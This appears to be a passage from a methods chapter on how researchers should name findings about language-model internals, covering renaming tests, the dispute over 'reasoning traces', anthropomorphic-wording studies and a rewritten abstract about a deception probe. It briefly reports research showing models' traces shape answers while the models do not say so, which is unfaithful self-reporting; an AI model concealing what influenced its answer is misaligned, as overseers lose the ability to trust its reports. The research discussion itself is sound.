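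Suppose a medical model states that it bases its diagnoses only on symptoms and ignores what the user suggests. A hospital could give it the same symptoms with different suggestions and see whether the diagnosis changes. If it doesn't, the statement is accurate in those cases, but the model may simply have learned to describe itself as careful. To test for introspection, the hospital would need several versions of the model that differ in how much suggestions sway them, and would check whether each version's description of itself matches its behaviour. It would also ask a second model, with access to the same conversations, to predict how much suggestions affect each version. If the second model's predictions are just as accurate, the hospital has no reason to prefer the versions' own descriptions.

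## How to word a finding about a model's internals

Researchers who have tested a claim about a model still have to decide what to call the result. They can keep the psychological term and define it, add a qualifier such as "functional", use a neutral technical name, or coin a new word.

### Four ways to name a result

An author who describes a model's internals with a human word should choose the one with the fewest untested implications. For example, Anthropic's researchers labelled one feature "known entities" because it becomes active for familiar names and suppresses Claude's default refusal to answer. They could have written that Claude "knows" who the person is, and defined "knows" to mean that the feature is active. The familiar word would help readers see why the result matters, and the definition would let other researchers check it. But readers may forget the definition and take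 "knows" in its ordinary sense, and the feature can be active when Claude has no information beyond the name. "Recognizes" would be safer, because people often recognize a name without knowing anything about the person.

The definition also has to appear where people will see it. LaCroix and colleagues point out that the original chain-of-thought paper included a caveat, yet the technical reports for GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 credited the method with better "reasoning capabilities", which in practice meant better scores on standard benchmarks.

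A qualifier such as "quasi-" keeps the human word but signals caution. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the systems we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) explains that interpretationists define belief itself this way, while Chalmers is defining a new term and not offering a theory of belief. Suppose a coding model keeps calling a function that exists only in version 3 of a library. Two engineers can agree that it quasi-believes version 3 is installed, and fix the problem, even if they disagree about whether models believe anything.

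Some readers will take "quasi-belief" to mean that the model has no real beliefs, a question Chalmers's definition leaves open. The term can also mislead when an author uses it for a probe result, because the definition is about behaviour, which a probe doesn't measure. "Functional belief" suggests a state that does what beliefs do, so an author who uses it should list which of those functions the study tested.

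A neutral name for the "known entities" feature might be "refusal-suppressing feature". It describes what the researchers observed and suggests little else, but it leaves out the interesting part, which is the connection with familiar names. A newly coined word has no misleading associations at first, but readers have to learn it and can't use it to find related work in psychology.

### The renaming test

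McDermott proposed a way to check whether a name is being used in place of an argument. A researcher who had called a program's main loop UNDERSTAND should rename it G0034, then see whether anyone still believes that it "implements some part of understanding". *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes the passage and calls for more descriptive language and rigorous tests in place of such names. When McDermott renamed STATE-OF-MIND in his diagram of happiness, he got IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which he thought looked much more dubious. *Read the Sequences* replaces every name, leaving G1071(G1072, G1073), from which nobody could tell that the program was about happiness.

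Removing the psychological name loses less when it belongs to a feature in a trained network, because the measurements remain. "G0034 becomes active when a question mentions Michael Jordan" is still true, and so is "G0034 suppresses refusals". But "when G0034 is active, Claude's answer rests on knowledge" is now more clearly a claim that needs testing. Replacing all the psychological terms in a claim is more useful than replacing just one. If a reviewer replaces only "knows" in "the model knows that the user is lying", they may overlook "lying", which the study may not have tested either.

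Replacing a human word with a meaningless code also removes useful hypotheses that the word suggested. Someone who believes that Paris is in France should reject the statement that it isn't, so the word "belief" gives researchers a reason to test truth probes on negated sentences, which a code like "G0034" does not. Similarly, "introspection" suggests comparing a model's account of itself with an outsider's guess, as Nisbett and Wilson did with people. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes such borrowing as "useful, but never neutral". It makes sense to use the human word when planning experiments and the code when checking the conclusions. If experiments keep confirming the hypotheses that the human word suggests, researchers have a good reason to restore it.

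### The dispute over "reasoning traces"

Reasoning models write a long text before they answer, and researchers usually call it a reasoning trace, a thinking trace or a chain of thought. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) want the field to drop these names. They think the names encourage people to assume that the text shows how the model reached its answer, and that a longer text means more effort. They accept that writing the text makes answers more accurate and that parts of it may make sense to a reader, but they object to using how sensible it seems to decide whether to trust the answer.

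Much of their evidence comes from Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*. It is hard to check pages of ordinary prose for errors, so they trained small transformers to solve mazes and to write out the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, before giving a path. A* scores each cell it reaches with

f = g + h,

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. A cell that is 5 steps from the start, and 3 columns and 4 rows from the goal, scores 5 + 7 = 12. The algorithm always continues from the open cell with the lowest score. Because it follows fixed rules, a program can check every step that a model writes.

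Some models were trained on correct traces. Others were trained on swapped traces, in which each maze was followed by another maze's search steps and then its own correct path. The table shows how often the models found a correct path through new mazes of the kind they had trained on.

| Traces used in training | Mazes without loops | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Swapped | 83.3% | 89.1% |

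The models trained on swapped traces did better than the others, even though they never wrote a valid trace before a correct path. A model trained on paths alone solved only 10.0% of the mazes without loops. Mixing correct and swapped traces in the training data lowered accuracy, so a consistent pattern may matter more than correct content. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the cave model trained on correct traces from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the validity of its traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

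These results show that a trace can improve a model's answers without containing the reasoning behind them. They are weaker evidence about large language models, whose training data wasn't designed to make the trace irrelevant, although Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results after fine-tuning an existing model with 8 billion parameters. When the model trained on correct traces found a path through a maze without loops, its trace was completely valid 97.7% of the time. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that a reliable connection between trace and answer would have produced 100%, but that is a demanding standard, because a single wrong step makes a trace invalid. Their argument is stronger for unfamiliar problems, because in a model trained on fewer mazes, the figure fell to 51.8% for mazes that needed longer searches than any in training.

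There is evidence that reasoning traces influence large models' answers. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won’t Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial reasoning into models' traces. This affected the answers, but the models didn't mention the influence. A trace can therefore help produce an answer without being a faithful explanation of it. *State over Tokens* (2025) accepts both points but argues that we also need to say what the text is. It describes the text as stored state that the model uses to continue the computation.

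Kambhampati and colleagues prefer the term "derivational trace" for the text a model produces before its answer, but it is less neutral than they intend. A derivation is a series of steps that leads to a conclusion, and they deny that the text has to be one. "Intermediate tokens", which they also use, is more neutral.

The evidence about effort is more mixed. The maze models tended to produce longer traces for harder mazes, where A* needed more steps. The rank correlations between trace length and the number of A* steps were 0.41 and 0.51, although the ordinary correlations were only 0.01 for one model and 0.20 for the other. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that length is largely unrelated to difficulty, but *Performative Thinking?* (2025) describes the relationship more accurately as a loose correlation. However, Kambhampati and colleagues report that a model trained on complex mazes often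 wrote extremely long traces even for a grid with nothing between the start and the goal.

Large models often produce longer traces for problems that take people longer. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found this for the open model GPT-OSS-120B even after allowing for the length of the question, since longer questions take people longer to read. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, found that changing the effort setting of two such models didn't change how closely they matched people. Researchers still disagree about what the match shows. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) cites an exchange in which de Varda and colleagues defended the link between traces and accuracy against Vankov and colleagues. "Thinking effort" is a reasonable hypothesis for the kinds of problem researchers have compared, but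 the empty grid shows why nobody should assume it for a new kind.

The case for renaming is weakest on trust. Kambhampati and colleagues write that traces make users more likely to accept wrong answers, citing *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). In that experiment, 125 people judged a model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems, and half of the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answers accepted 54.2% of the wrong ones, and those who also saw the traces accepted 54.0%. The traces did raise acceptance of correct answers, from 60.4% to 75.0%. These figures show no sign of a harmful effect, though with 25 people in each group, a modest one is still possible. The experiment also didn't vary what the traces were called, so it couldn't show that a new name would help.

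### Whether wording changes what readers conclude

A larger experiment did vary the wording and found little effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people in the United States seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. One version included phrases such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", where the other had "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read alarming articles about the dangers of AI. Participants answered questions before and after reading, for example about who is responsible when AI causes harm and whether it will replace doctors. The analysis included 815 people.

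Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means the data are five times as probable under that hypothesis as under the alternative. For both technologies together, the factors favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and were inconclusive on the other. The alarming articles clearly worsened people's views of AI's impact on society and lowered their confidence in safety testing. A single reading can therefore change opinions, but the human-like wording had hardly any effect on them.

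This is compatible with the effect of mental verbs in the potato-field experiment. Hindennach and colleagues asked about awareness, which the verbs directly suggested, while Hou and colleagues asked for opinions about AI in general. Neither experiment tested whether readers of a research abstract draw conclusions that the study doesn't support. Disclaimers, such as a note that "knows" has only a functional sense, also seem to be untested. Hou and colleagues suspect that the substance of a text matters more than its style. If so, telling readers what a study didn't test should help more than replacing a verb, but researchers would have to test this too.

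### A rewritten abstract

Suppose a reviewer receives this invented abstract:

> A language model knows when it is being deceived. A probe on the model's activations detects deception with 91% accuracy, and steering along the probe's direction makes the model 12 percentage points more likely to challenge a customer. The model is therefore aware of dishonesty and could warn its operators.

The researchers wrote 2,000 refund requests and gave the model the order record for each. In half of the requests, the customer's story contradicted the record. The model asked for proof of purchase in 31% of its replies without steering and 43% with it. Steering with random vectors of the same length changed the rate by at most 2 percentage points.

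If the reviewer replaces "knows", "deceived", "aware" and "dishonesty" with codes, the two measurements survive, but the opening and closing claims lose their support. "Deceived" is as much of a problem as "knows". The probe may simply detect a mismatch with the record, which would also occur if an honest customer misremembered a date. A better abstract would be:

> We gave one language model 2,000 refund requests, half of which contradicted an order record in the model's input. A probe on the model's activations correctly classified 91% of new requests of the same kind, where guessing would get 50%. We call the probe's direction the "contradiction direction", meaning only that it separates these two groups. Adding it to the activations raised the share of replies that asked for proof of purchase from 31% to 43%, while adding random vectors changed the share by at most 2 points. The activations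 therefore contain information that distinguishes the groups, and changing them along this direction can affect the replies. We did not test whether the direction separates lies from honest mistakes, whether the model relies on it when we do not intervene, whether it affects other decisions, or whether the model can report a contradiction or is aware of one.

The researchers can still explain in their introduction that they looked for such a direction because people who suspect a lie often ask for proof. That keeps the useful hypothesis without presenting it as a result. To justify "knows", they would need to test honest mistakes and lies that no record contradicts, check whether removing the direction makes the model ask for proof less often, and apply the other standards for belief.

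The suggestion about warning operators needs its own test, because 91% accuracy on a balanced set can mean many false alarms in practice. Suppose 200 of 10,000 customers lie and the probe classifies 91% of each group correctly. It would flag 182 liars and 882 honest customers, so only about 17% of those flagged would be lying.

### A checklist for reviewers

1. Does each conclusion still follow when a meaningless code replaces every psychological word? McDermott's diagram of happiness failed this test.
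2. Do the title and abstract stay within the definition? The title of the chain-of-thought paper went further than its text.
3. Could the probe be detecting something that usually accompanies the property? Some truth probes failed on negated sentences.
4. Did the researchers intervene before claiming that something influenced the output? The heavy attention weight on "waste" in a film review was not enough to show this.
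5. Are there control trials, and how many false alarms did they produce? Without control trials, the reports from Gemma's base version would have looked like detection.
6. Could an outsider with the same text match the model's report about itself? Outsiders matched models' judgements of their own temperature.
7. Does the argument rely on another implication of the word that nobody tested? For example, GY's blindsight shows that awareness doesn't follow from attention.
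8. If the authors deny that a model has an ability, did their test also require something unrelated? Asking models to judge sentences made some of them look worse at grammar than they were.
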